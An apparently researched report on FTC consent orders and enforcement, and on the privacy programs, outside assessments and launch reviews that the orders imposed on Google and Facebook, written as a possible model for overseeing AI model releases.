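# Product launch reviews required by FTC consent orders, and their use as a model for AI releases

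## What an FTC consent order is and how it binds a company

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US agency that enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. When it believes that a company has misled or harmed its customers, it often settles the case with a consent order, in which the company accepts binding duties, usually for 20 years, without admitting the allegations. Since 2011, some of these orders have regulated how a company prepares its products as well as what it may say about them. Google had to set up an ongoing privacy program, with risk assessments, safeguards, staff and tests, after it launched its social network Buzz. Since 2020, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) has had to complete a launch review, a documented internal check, before a product or change goes live.

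Could a similar order or law govern the release of AI models to users outside the developer? Developers in the United States largely decide for themselves whether a new model has passed enough testing to go to the public. Any answer has to start with what the FTC can order and how it can enforce its orders, both of which depend on one short provision of a 1914 law.

### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act (in Title 15 of the U.S. Code) prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It covers most businesses, with exceptions such as banks and air carriers, but does not list the forbidden acts. Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, each with its own test.

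The FTC (1983) explained its test for deception in a policy statement addressed to Congress. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, even if it deceives no one. If the seller targets a group such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. Promising to keep data private and then sharing it is clearly deceptive under this test. Deception is harder to show when a company makes few promises, although leaving out a fact can also deceive if consumers need it to avoid a false impression.

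A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. The FTC set out the modern test for unfairness in a letter to two senators in 1980, and Congress wrote a version of it into the statute in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Substantial injury usually means lost money, but unwarranted risks to health and safety can qualify, and so can a small harm to a large number of people. Emotional harm ordinarily does not qualify. The FTC said in the 1980 letter that hiring experts to test products in advance, which could prevent almost any injury, may be too expensive to be practicable for individuals. When the FTC weighs the injury against the benefits, it also counts the costs of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate.

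### Why a first offence usually brings no fine

A company can treat consumers unfairly or deceptively and still owe the government nothing. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC seek civil penalties, which are fines payable to the Treasury, only against a company that has violated an FTC order already binding on it, knowingly violated a trade regulation rule, or knowingly engaged in a practice that the FTC has already condemned in a case against somebody else. The FTC may start writing a trade regulation rule only if it has reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and it must offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination. Some narrower consumer laws also carry penalties, but a company that misleads people in a new way will often fall outside all of these provisions. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains that the FTC normally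 cannot get civil penalties just because an advertisement was unfair or deceptive.

Under that last route, an earlier case counts only if the FTC decided it without a settlement, so a consent order with one company does not expose its competitors to penalties. When the FTC announced the Google settlement in March 2011, its lead attorney said on Twitter that the terms applied only to Google, but that the rest of the industry should treat them as a guide.

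Refunds to consumers, which are separate from penalties, have also become harder to win. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*, a lawyers' review of recent FTC settlements, explains that the Supreme Court's AMG ruling stopped the FTC from obtaining money for consumers under Section 13(b), the provision that lets it go straight to a federal court. The FTC can still seek redress after winning an administrative order, but it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The order itself is therefore the most valuable thing the FTC can obtain for many first offences.

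### From investigation to final order

A consumer protection case begins with an investigation that the FTC normally keeps confidential. The agency's main tool is the civil investigative demand, which lets it require documents, testimony and written answers (FTC, 2025). A company that receives one may ask the full Commission to narrow or cancel it. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

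The Commission may issue a complaint if the investigation gives it "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Opportunity to submit a proposed consent order* (1975), a company under investigation may offer to settle by submitting a signed agreement through the FTC's staff. Once the Commission has issued a complaint, the company can use this procedure only in limited circumstances.

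The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) prescribes much of what the agreement contains. The company may settle by admitting only the facts that give the FTC jurisdiction. It gives up its right to findings of fact, further hearings and a court challenge to the order, and the agreement may state that signing is not an admission of a violation. The order then has the same force as one that the FTC wins after a trial. No side agreement or informal understanding may change its terms, although the FTC and the courts may use the complaint to interpret them. A company that has agreed to review its products before launch is therefore bound by the order's written terms, regardless of what its lawyers and the FTC's staff said during negotiations.

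The FTC then publishes the proposed order with an explanation and accepts public comments, normally for 30 days. Afterwards it either withdraws its acceptance or issues the complaint and the final order together. The order usually becomes final when the FTC serves it on the company. The company then has 60 days, unless the order sets another deadline, to report in detail how it is complying.

A company that refuses to settle gets a trial before an administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency. Either side may appeal to the Commission, and the company may then appeal to a federal court, which has to accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them. Most of the limits on FTC orders come from cases that companies fought, because companies that settle give up the right to challenge their orders.

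### What a violation costs

Once an order is final, the company can be fined for violating it, although it could not be fined for the original conduct. The current maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The maximum normally rises each year with inflation, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without price data for October 2025. Vought (2026), the White House budget director, told agencies in a memorandum, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, to keep the 2025 amounts.

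The FTC cannot impose this penalty itself. The government has to sue in a federal district court, which sets the amount and may also order the company to take specific steps. Each violation is a separate offence, and if a company continues to disobey, each day counts as another. At the current maximum, a single failure that continues for a full year could cost about $19.4 million. That is a serious sum for a small firm but a trivial one for Google or Meta, so whether the penalty is significant for a very large company depends almost entirely on what the government counts as a separate violation.

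The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019) shows how the FTC counted violations in the largest case, in which the government accused Facebook of violating its first consent order. The FTC based its penalty range on about 900 million views of Facebook pages that carried allegedly deceptive statements about privacy, counting each view as one violation. The $5 billion settlement came to roughly $5.56 per view. The motion compared this with two contested cases, in which a court ordered Dish Network to pay $168 million, or $2.54 for each of 66 million violations, and Reader's Digest paid about ten cents for each of nearly 18 million violations. The Reader's Digest case arose from sweepstakes mailings, and OpenJurist's *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc*, a copy of the appeal decision, describes one campaign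 of about two million imitation bonds.

At today's maximum, 900 million violations would come to nearly $48 trillion. That is too large to be a practical limit, so the actual penalty depends on negotiation or a judge's sense of proportion. This method of counting also suits some duties better than others. Violations from a false statement on a web page multiply with its audience, but a skipped launch review happens inside the company, where no user sees it. If a court counted each skipped review as a single violation, a company that skipped a hundred would face a maximum of about $5.3 million. The government could argue for counting by day or by affected user, which would raise the sum enormously, but the statute does not settle whether a court would have to agree.

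### Fencing-in relief

The FTC may write terms that are broader than the conduct it has found unlawful, a remedy known as fencing-in relief. Otherwise, a company ordered to stop lying about one product could easily evade the order with its next one. Launch reviews are based on the same idea, since they apply to products that did not exist when the order was issued.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this idea in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), a case about television commercials in which a shaving cream appeared to shave sandpaper but the "sandpaper" was a plexiglass mock-up. The FTC's order forbade presenting undisclosed mock-ups of this kind as proof in advertisements for any product. The Court upheld the order, repeating from an earlier decision that companies caught violating the Act "must expect some fencing in." It also required that the remedy be reasonably related to the unlawful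 practice, and that the order be clear and precise because the penalties for breaking it may be severe. Under the rules of the time, a company that was honestly unsure whether a planned step would comply could ask the FTC in advance.

How broad an order may be depends on the company's conduct. *Telebrands Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Duncan, 2006), a federal appeals court decision, concerned a seller of electronic belts that supposedly gave their wearers firm stomachs without exercise. An administrative law judge had limited the order to products connected with health and fitness. The Commission widened it so that the company needed evidence for claims about the safety, performance or benefits of anything it sold, and the court enforced the wider version. Courts consider how serious and deliberate the violation was, how easily the company could use the same tactic for other products,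 and whether it has a history of violations. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weak showing on another. In this case, the serious, deliberate violation and the ease of repeating it were enough. The court left open whether the company's three earlier consent orders, signed without admitting liability, could count as a history of violations.

By this reasoning, the FTC can reasonably require checks on a company's later launches if it misled users when it launched one online service, because the same staff and habits produce them. The case is weaker for duties with little connection to the original offence. For example, a privacy order could hardly require electrical safety tests. In a settlement, though, the company waives its right to object that a term goes too far, so the FTC can obtain duties that it might have struggled to defend on appeal.

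### Administrative orders and court orders

The orders described so far are administrative orders, which the Commission issues itself. The FTC can also ask a federal judge for an injunction, and a settlement can take the form of a court order signed by the judge. Breaching an administrative order leads to a new lawsuit for civil penalties, whereas breaching a court order is contempt of court, which the judge who issued the order can punish in the existing case. Pryor (2023), in an appeal by the supplement maker Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, dealt with contempt sanctions that grew out of a nearly twenty-year-old FTC lawsuit over weight-loss products.

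Court orders and administrative orders also differ in who can change them. A court decides whether to alter its own order, while the Commission can reopen an administrative order, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it. The Commission tried to use this power against Meta in 2023.

Facebook's 2019 settlement used both a court order and an administrative order. The court order imposed a $5 billion penalty and required Facebook to consent to a new administrative order, which contained the detailed duties and was to last 20 years. The court kept jurisdiction over its own order, and the Department of Justice gained the same rights as the FTC to see compliance documents and monitor the company. Judges have a limited role in approving such settlements. The Department of Justice told the court that it had only to find the settlement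 fair, adequate, reasonable and in the public interest, and did not have to decide whether Facebook had broken the law or whether a tougher deal was possible.

### Three designs of launch review

Legal duties to review products before launch can differ in who makes the final decision. In the lightest design, the company's own staff assess the risks, choose the safeguards and approve the launch, and the company keeps records that the FTC can request later. This takes little time, and the company's engineers know the product better than any outsider. But the people who judge the risk work for the business that wants to launch, and the records are reliable only if staff write them candidly.

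Under another design, the company still decides when to launch, but an independent professional periodically checks whether its reviews took place and whether they worked. The 2011 Google order relied on these outside assessments, and the 2020 Facebook order combines them with the company's own review of each launch. An outside assessment can expose a review that exists only on paper. However, it comes too late to prevent harm from any particular product, which is a serious problem mainly when the company cannot withdraw the product.

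The strictest design requires an outsider to approve a product before the company can launch it. The company loses out from any delay, and an outsider who is slow, overcautious or short of staff can hold up a harmless product. The FTC proposed something close to this design for Meta in 2023.

American merger law is a useful comparison because it makes companies wait but doesn't require them to obtain approval. The parties to a large merger must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice, then wait a set number of days. Either agency can extend the wait by demanding more information, and companies that close the deal early face injunctions and civil penalties. When the period ends, the parties may go ahead unless the government persuades a court to stop them. A similar rule for product launches would give an outsider time to examine a product before the public gets it, while leaving the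 burden of stopping the launch on the government.

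## 2010–2019: Google Buzz and the first required privacy program

The FTC first required a company to run a comprehensive privacy program because of Google's badly handled launch of Buzz, a social network it added to Gmail on February 9, 2010. To give users ready-made contacts, Google used the people they emailed and chatted with most to create lists of followers and people to follow. Other Gmail users could see these lists, and search engines could index them if the user had a Google profile, according to *In re Google Buzz*, a case history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group.

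A list of frequent contacts can reveal who somebody's doctor, lawyer or lover is. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC v. Google Saga* (2012) gives worse examples from the FTC's complaint: abusive former partners, people users had obtained restraining orders against, and clients of mental health professionals. Google changed the service twice within four days, so that Buzz suggested people to follow instead of adding them automatically. Other people could still follow users who didn't block them, and EPIC complained to the FTC a week after the launch.

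All the FTC's charges were for deception. When it announced the settlement in March 2011, the FTC alleged that some Gmail users were enrolled in parts of Buzz even after they clicked "Nah, go to my inbox" instead of "Sweet! Check out Buzz." It said Google had not adequately told users who accepted that their most frequent contacts would become public by default, and that the "Turn Off Buzz" option did not fully remove users from the network. It also alleged that Google broke its privacy policy's promise to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose, and that it falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor principles, a voluntary scheme for moving personal data from the European Union to the United States.

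A review before launch could probably have prevented most of this. A reviewer who compared the plan for Buzz with the privacy policy would have seen that Google was about to reuse email data without asking users, and a tester could have clicked "Nah" to check whether the button worked. The FTC did not accuse Google of failing to make such checks, but the settlement imposed a broader duty to manage privacy risks.

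### The terms of the 2011 order

The order applies to all of Google's products and lasts 20 years. Google paid the FTC nothing and, as is usual, admitted no violation in the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The FTC issued the order in October 2011 without changes, which EPIC criticized in *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011).

Part I bars Google from misrepresenting, "expressly or by implication," how far it protects the privacy of users' information, including why it collects the information and how much control users have over it. A second paragraph bars false claims about belonging to or complying with any government or private privacy or security program. The information covered includes names, email addresses, contact lists, physical location, persistent identifiers such as IP addresses, and anything Google combines with them.

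If a product change would share a user's information with a third party, contrary to the practices Google stated when it collected the information, Part II requires Google to first give clear notice and obtain "express affirmative consent." The notice must be separate from the privacy policy and terms of use. The FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) explains that this requirement applies only to users whom Google can identify at the time, such as those who have logged in.

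Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch voted for the settlement but had substantial reservations about Part II. He argued that Google had promised to ask for consent but had never promised that users would have to opt in. The clause also covered every product and every new kind of sharing, however trivial. Rosch suspected that Google might have accepted such a burden in the hope that the FTC would later impose it on competitors. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Google Buzz Proposed Consent Order*, a consumer group's comment, argued instead for extending the consent requirement beyond sharing with third parties. The FTC kept the third-party limit, which became important within months.

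Part III requires Google to have a written privacy program designed to address privacy risks in "the development and management of new and existing products and services for consumers." Google must put one or more employees in charge and identify foreseeable risks of unauthorized collection, use or disclosure of data. This risk assessment must consider employee training and "product design, development, and research." Google must also adopt controls and regularly test or monitor them, choose contractors that can protect the data, and adjust the program when tests or changes in the business show a need.

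Under Part IV, Google must hire an independent professional to assess the program within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The assessor must describe the privacy controls, explain why they suit Google's size and data, and certify that they worked well enough throughout the period to give reasonable assurance of privacy. The remaining parts cover records, notices and reports to the FTC. Google must keep for five years documents that call its compliance into question, but it does not have to tell the FTC when a privacy incident occurs.

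### The launch review that Google built

Part III implied a launch review, because Google could hardly have assessed the risks in product design without looking at some products before launch. But it did not require Google to check each product separately, put its decision in writing, or name a person to approve the launch. Google could have argued that periodically assessing its general design practices was enough.

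In practice, Google went further than the text. By 2018, product teams had to complete a Privacy Design Document before launching any product that Google defined as "privacy-impacting," according to EY's *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Google LLC's Privacy Program* (2022), a June 2018 letter by the accounting firm that EPIC obtained from the FTC and published years later. The document described:

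- the product and the data it would collect;
- how Google would use the data and with whom it would share them;
- the controls that would protect the data.

A privacy reviewer examined the document before Google approved the launch. Hundreds of company lawyers helped product teams with these reviews. Groups of privacy specialists oversaw the process and could refer difficult cases to senior privacy staff. Separately, engineers audited code for privacy problems, and once a year product managers and technical leads either confirmed that the applicable privacy policies were accurate or identified needed changes.

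Google itself decided which products affected privacy and therefore needed the document. A team that wrongly classified a feature as harmless could avoid the review, unless another check caught the mistake.

Google had partly built its review before the FTC's 2011 order made it permanent and opened it to regular assessment. The company was already in trouble with regulators because its Street View cars, which photographed streets for its maps, had also collected data from private Wi-Fi networks. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada visited Google in July 2010, it discussed privacy measures that the company was already putting in place. eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Complaint Settled with FTC* reports that Google created the post of its privacy director, Alma Whitten, after the Street View incident. In August 2011, two months before the FTC order became final, Google announced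 that it had introduced new documentation for engineering projects, a team to review and sometimes audit them, and more training. Google also said in the announcement, which the blog technodroid9 (2011) reposted, that a British regulator had found "reasonable assurance" that it had made the changes it promised after the Wi-Fi case.

### What the outside assessors examined

In January 2012, Google told the FTC that it had hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor and was going to "exceptional lengths" to inform users about its data practices, according to the Benton Institute's *Google tells FTC of progress on privacy*. PwC completed the first assessment on June 22, 2012, and gave the certification the order required, concluding that Google's controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance of privacy.

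EPIC obtained a copy through a freedom of information request, but outsiders could not judge how PwC had reached this conclusion. The FTC had withheld the procedures for assessing controls, the techniques for identifying risks and the types of personal data that Google collected, as EPIC complained in *EPIC FOIA Uncovers Google’s Privacy Assessment for Consent Order Compliance* (2012). Parts of PwC's findings on effectiveness were also blacked out, according to NFOIC's *Google privacy audit leaves lingering questions*.

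EY's later letter describes its method in more detail. For the two years to April 2018, EY interviewed staff from departments including engineering, security and internal audit. It also watched how controls worked and inspected documents, using samples where appropriate. EY first checked whether a control was suitable, then whether Google had carried it out regularly and kept evidence.

Google's management, however, wrote the seven criteria and the list of controls that EY tested, based on the company's own assessment of its risks. EY checked that the criteria were relevant, objective, measurable and complete, but "complete" meant that they addressed the risks Google had identified. This method can show whether staff filled in the Privacy Design Document before launch, but is much less likely to reveal a risk that Google had overlooked or a decision to launch that an outsider would have opposed.

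### The Safari penalty

Google violated the order almost immediately, according to the FTC. Google let people opt out of its advertising cookies, small files that track browsing, by installing a plugin. It offered no plugin for Apple's Safari browser, but told Safari users that the browser's default settings had the same effect because they blocked such cookies. For several months in 2011 and 2012, Google bypassed those settings and placed the cookies.

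The government sued in August 2012 under both paragraphs of Part I. It alleged that Google had misrepresented how much control Safari users had over the collection of their data, and had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose members must disclose their data practices. Google denied any violation but agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order. It also had to make its cookies on Safari browsers expire, and keep the system for doing so until February 2014.

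Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, told the court that the penalty was far too small. The maximum was $16,000 per violation, so the penalty equaled the maximum for only about 1,400 violations. The group calculated that the maximum would have been more than $3 billion if one in a thousand Safari users had seen the false statement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in its *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment*. The FTC had not alleged that consumers lost money or that the cookies earned Google significant revenue, and the court deferred to the agency's judgment. The settlement did not require Google to delete the information it had already gathered. The parties said that this information was out of date and that Google had anonymized the IP addresses.

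A launch reviewer could have caught the problem by comparing the new advertising code with what Google told Safari users on another page. A reviewer who saw only a description of the code and its data flows could easily have missed the contradiction. The annual confirmation of privacy policies that EY later described is a better check for this kind of error, if it includes help pages. If the code went live before the order took effect, a review limited to new launches would not have covered it.

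The case raises questions about the outside assessment, because PwC's assessment period included months in which the cookies were in use. The period covered the first 180 days after Google received the order on October 28, 2011, and ended in April 2012. PwC certified the program about seven weeks before the government filed its complaint. The FTC brought no charge under Part III. It is easier to prove that a published statement was false than that a large company's whole privacy program was unreasonable. The settlement left open what Part III required of a product launch.

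### EPIC's attempt to enforce the order

In January 2012, Google announced that it would start combining the data it held on each user across more than 60 services, including Gmail and YouTube, on March 1. EPIC believed this violated the first three parts of the order, and sued the FTC on February 8 to make it act before the change. The FTC replied that the court had no power to review its enforcement decisions.

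The court dismissed the case on February 24, according to EPIC, because the decision to enforce the order belonged to the FTC. The judge acknowledged "serious concerns" about the change but did not decide whether it broke the order. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on March 5, four days after Google made the change. Users and campaign groups can complain to the FTC about a breach, but under this ruling they cannot force the agency to sue.

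A launch review would not have stopped the change, because Google's leaders already knew about it. They had chosen the new policy deliberately and announced it five weeks in advance. A reviewer inside the company might have recommended asking users first, but Google was free to reject that advice. EPIC's argument under Part II also had an obvious problem, since the consent requirement covers sharing with third parties and Google was combining data within one company. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had wanted to close this gap. Dutch law did cover combining data within a company, and in 2014 the Dutch data protection authority ordered Google to obtain "unambiguous consent" for combining data from different services or face fines of up to $19 million.

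### The Google+ exposure

In October 2018, Google disclosed that a software flaw in Google+, the social network it had launched in 2011, had let outside apps read profile details that users had not made public, such as their email address, occupation and age. The flaw may have affected up to 500,000 accounts, and up to 438 apps may have used the faulty interface. Google had found and fixed the flaw in March but did not disclose it for about seven months. It said it had no evidence of misuse, but it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that an internal memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention.

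Google believed that the flaw appeared after the interface was launched, when engineers changed other code in Google+, so a review of the original launch would have found nothing wrong. Reviewing every later change might have helped, but only if the reviews tested what data an app could actually read. The Privacy Design Document recorded how a product was supposed to handle data, and the intended design here was fine. Google's privacy code audits were more relevant, but they did not catch the flaw before it reached users.

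In December 2018, Google disclosed a second flaw, which a software update had introduced the month before. It affected about 52.5 million users. Google found and fixed this one within a week. Because the flaw came from a specific update, testing that update before release would have had a good chance of catching it.

The first flaw also exposed a weakness in the assessments. Google discovered the flaw during the period EY was assessing, three months before EY signed its letter. The letter described how Google's staff reported and handled privacy incidents but did not mention Google+. Either EY did not know about the flaw or it did not think the flaw belonged in the letter. Because the order did not require Google to report incidents, the FTC could have received the letter without learning about the flaw.

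### Whether the order improved Google's practice

The best evidence in the order's favor is how much routine privacy work Google was still doing seven years later. New employees had to take privacy training within 90 days, internal auditors tested the program, and product teams could not launch a product that affected privacy without a written review. Companies often lose interest in such procedures once a scandal has passed, and a 20-year order with regular assessments makes that harder. The order also let the FTC penalize Google over Safari, which it could not have done for a first offence.

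Some lawyers thought in 2011 that the order demanded too much. Balasubramani argued in *The FTC’s Proposed Settlement With Google Over Buzz Privacy Breaches* that Google had fixed Buzz reasonably quickly and was unlikely to repeat the mistake. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented in the same post, noted that Google was already doing some of what the order required. He expected the order to slow innovation at Google, but conceded that companies should perhaps resolve problems before putting users at risk.

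The evidence that the program prevented harm is weak. EY's letter describes the review process in detail but gives no count of the launches that reviewers changed, delayed or stopped. Without those figures, outsiders may not be able to tell a strict review from a formality. The later failures show that the order could not be relied on to prevent false statements, unpopular decisions by management or coding errors, but they do not prove that the reviews were useless, because problems caught in review would not have become scandals.

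FTC staff continued to supervise Google, mostly out of public view. In August 2018, after a report that Google tracked users' locations even when they had opted out, the agency confirmed that it was reviewing the company's compliance. Emails that EPIC (2022) published show staff questioning Google in May 2019 about Brand Accounts, a type of Google account. But the Safari settlement is the only penalty the FTC is known to have obtained under the order. Google and YouTube paid $170 million in September 2019 to settle a case by the FTC and New York, but that case concerned a separate law on children's privacy.

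The assessments have also continued. A 2022 settlement between Google and state governments over location data refers to the assessor's reports under the FTC order, which were still due every two years. The most recent assessment known to be public, which EPIC requested in 2021, covers the period ending in April 2018. Four more assessment periods have ended since that date.

States and private plaintiffs have since won far more from Google than the FTC did. The 2022 settlement dealt with alleged misstatements about how Google collected, used and kept location data (State of New Jersey, 2022). Texas obtained $1.375 billion in May 2025 over location, biometric and browsing data (Mondaq, *Texas AG Secures $1.375 Billion From Google*), about 61 times the Safari penalty. A California jury found Google liable for invading users' privacy by collecting anonymized data contrary to its own disclosures.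 The judge left the class action intact but refused the users' request for further relief (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for Equitable Relief and Denying Motion to Decertify*, 2026).

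## 2012–2018: Facebook's first order, its outside assessments and Cambridge Analytica

In November 2011, Facebook agreed to almost the same privacy program as Google, after the FTC accused it of misleading users about who could see their information. Users could limit their profiles and posts to "Only Friends," but Facebook still shared that information with the developers of any apps their friends installed. To stop this, users had to change a setting on a separate page about apps. The FTC pointed out in its complaint that people who used no apps had no reason to open that page.

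The FTC issued the 2012 Order in July 2012 and served it on Facebook in August, when it became final. Facebook hired PwC, which was also Google's assessor, to assess its privacy program, and PwC gave the program a favorable opinion in 2013, 2015 and 2017. Between the 2015 and 2017 reports, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on tens of millions of Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy.

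### The terms of the 2012 Order

Part I of the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Facebook bars the company from misrepresenting how it protects users' information, including how much control users have, which third parties can get the information, and what Facebook does to verify those parties' safeguards. Part II requires Facebook to notify users and obtain their express consent before it shares their nonpublic information with a third party in a way that materially exceeds their privacy settings. Service providers that use the information only for Facebook and at its direction do not count as third parties.

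Part IV requires a written privacy program in nearly the same words as Google's order. The program must include contracts that oblige service providers to protect the data, and regular testing or monitoring of its controls. Like Google's order, Part IV does not require a separate review of each product before launch.

Part V required outside assessments on the same schedule as Google's, and the same certification that the controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. A senior FTC official had to approve the assessor, who needed at least three years of experience in privacy and data protection. The assessor also had to explain how Facebook's controls met or exceeded the requirements of Part IV.

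Facebook had to send only the first assessment to the FTC automatically. It could keep later ones on file until the FTC asked for them, and then had ten days to hand them over. The FTC could also demand the material behind each assessment, which Facebook had to keep for three years, and use it to check the assessor's conclusions.

### How PwC reached its opinion

PwC's assessments were attestations, in which a company's management makes a statement about the company, and an accountant tests the evidence for that statement and gives an opinion on it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes this kind of assessment from an audit, though people often call it one, because the company sets the standard, whereas an auditor uses criteria fixed in advance.

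Facebook's management began by writing a set of assertions about its privacy program and listing the controls that supported them. In 2015 it had nine assertions and 61 controls, according to a letter from Facebook (2015) to the FTC. The controls included an annual assessment of privacy risks and an annual "Privacy Summit," where staff reconsidered the risks and recommended changes. Another control was an ongoing review by a team called Privacy XFN, short for "cross-functional." This was probably the closest thing in the program to a launch review, but the FTC blacked out the description of how it worked before releasing the letter. Outsiders cannot tell how many products the team examined or whether it ever stopped one.

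PwC then tested the controls. Accounting standards required it to have only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and in practice a written policy often counted as evidence, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). A congressional staff member told MLex that an assessor might check whether new employees had to attend a training session, but not whether they followed the rules afterwards. PwC's first assessment covered samples of Facebook's data as well as its policies, the IAPP reported.

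Finally, PwC gave its opinion, and MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the 2017 version. PwC found that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance of privacy. This is the language of Part V, but PwC added that its opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion," a qualification that Part V does not contain. This qualification tied the opinion to the program as Facebook had described it, so a risk missing from the description could easily be missing from the opinion too.

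EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 assessment through a freedom of information request. The released reports describe Facebook's privacy initiatives, but the FTC heavily or completely blacked out the pages on its privacy measures and PwC's test results, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The results for one control became public because a senator asked about it.

### How Facebook replaced a control that PwC had faulted

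Facebook gave the makers of phones and other devices, including Apple, Microsoft and BlackBerry, special access to profile information. Some could retrieve data about users' friends, even friends who believed they had blocked such sharing. Facebook argued that the device makers were service providers, so it did not need the consent that Part II required for third parties.

For the first assessment, Facebook's control was a certification process that device makers had to complete before they got access. PwC tested this process on Facebook's partnerships with Microsoft and BlackBerry maker Research in Motion. It found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had monitored or assessed whether the companies complied with its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). PwC warned that without comprehensive monitoring it was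 harder to detect apps that applied users' privacy settings incorrectly. It still gave the overall program a favorable opinion.

Facebook then changed the control for the next two assessments, asserting that device makers had to agree to its data use policy. PwC's tests of the new control found no exceptions. The new test was far easier to pass, because a device maker could agree to the policy and then mishandle the data without affecting the result. Part IV of the order required Facebook to test or monitor whether its controls worked, and PwC had found little evidence of monitoring, though Facebook could point out that the order also called for contracts with service providers.

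The FTC received PwC's warning in 2013. The public learned of it five years later, when Senator Ron Wyden shared a letter from Facebook with reporters. By then, device makers had gained access to personal data on hundreds of millions of users, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*.

### The FTC's questions about acquisitions

FTC staff read the assessments and sometimes challenged them. Emails obtained by EPIC (2018) show that staff thought PwC's 2015 report left it unclear whether or how Facebook had addressed the effects of its acquisitions on its privacy program. In June 2015, they asked PwC to verify in detail what it had covered for each company Facebook had bought.

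Facebook replied that an acquired company's technology went through the privacy program once Facebook built it into its own products. PwC confirmed that it had left independently operated affiliates out of its assessment, except where they used Facebook's controls, because the order required a privacy program for Facebook. A company could therefore buy a service with many users and keep most of that service's practices out of the assessment by running it separately.

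In 2015, Facebook added a control for the risks of acquisitions. The FTC asked about the scope again in June 2017, and Facebook assured it that PwC had tested both the new control and how the program applied to acquired companies. PwC replied with two short paragraphs confirming that Facebook's description matched PwC's report. The FTC's staff had found a real gap, but they seem to have relied on letters from Facebook and PwC to establish whether Facebook had closed it.

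### Cambridge Analytica and the 2017 report

In November 2013, Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher in the United Kingdom, created a Facebook app for his studies. In June 2014, he agreed to collect data for Cambridge Analytica, which wanted to target political advertisements by personality. The SEC (2019), the US securities regulator, described the method when it sued Facebook for misleading investors about the episode. A surveying firm paid about 270,000 Facebook users to install the app and take a personality test. The app also collected the names, birth dates, locations and page "likes" of their friends. Kogan worked out how likes correlated with test answers, then used them to predict the personalities of tens of millions of people who had not taken the test.

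Facebook's rules at the time allowed apps to collect friends' data, but prohibited developers from selling it or passing it to anyone who intended to profit from it. Kogan gave Cambridge Analytica data on about 30 million US users, more than 100 for each person who took the test. EPIC puts the number of Facebook users affected at 87 million. The events overlapped with three of PwC's assessment periods:

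| Date | Event | Assessment period |
|---|---|---|
| Summer and fall 2014 | Kogan collects the data and sends the first personality scores | February 2013 to February 2015 |
| By the end of May 2015 | Kogan finishes sending data on about 30 million US users | February 2015 to February 2017 |
| December 2015 | The Guardian reports the story; Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirm to Facebook that he passed on personality scores | February 2015 to February 2017 |
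| June 2016 | Kogan tells Facebook that he also passed on the underlying user data | February 2015 to February 2017 |
| April 12, 2017 | PwC reports that Facebook's controls worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017 | February 2017 to February 2019 |
| March 16, 2018 | Facebook publicly acknowledges that it learned of the violation in 2015 | February 2017 to February 2019 |

*Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that PwC found no problems in a period when Facebook already knew about the leak. More than 30 Facebook employees, including senior managers in the privacy group, knew that Kogan had broken the rules. It remains unclear whether any of them told PwC, but the Guardian's article had been public for 16 months when PwC signed its report.

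One developer's violation does not prove that a privacy program was ineffective. Facebook contacted Kogan on the day the article appeared and told him and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, which it could have cited as evidence that its enforcement worked. But it investigated only because of the article, and for six months it did not know that Cambridge Analytica had received the underlying data as well as the scores. An assessor who traced this incident would have learned a good deal about how Facebook detected misuse and checked that developers had deleted data.

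### What the government alleged in 2019

The FTC reopened its investigation of Facebook in March 2018. The resulting lawsuit, the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), contained five counts under the 2012 Order and one under the FTC Act. Facebook settled for $5 billion, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

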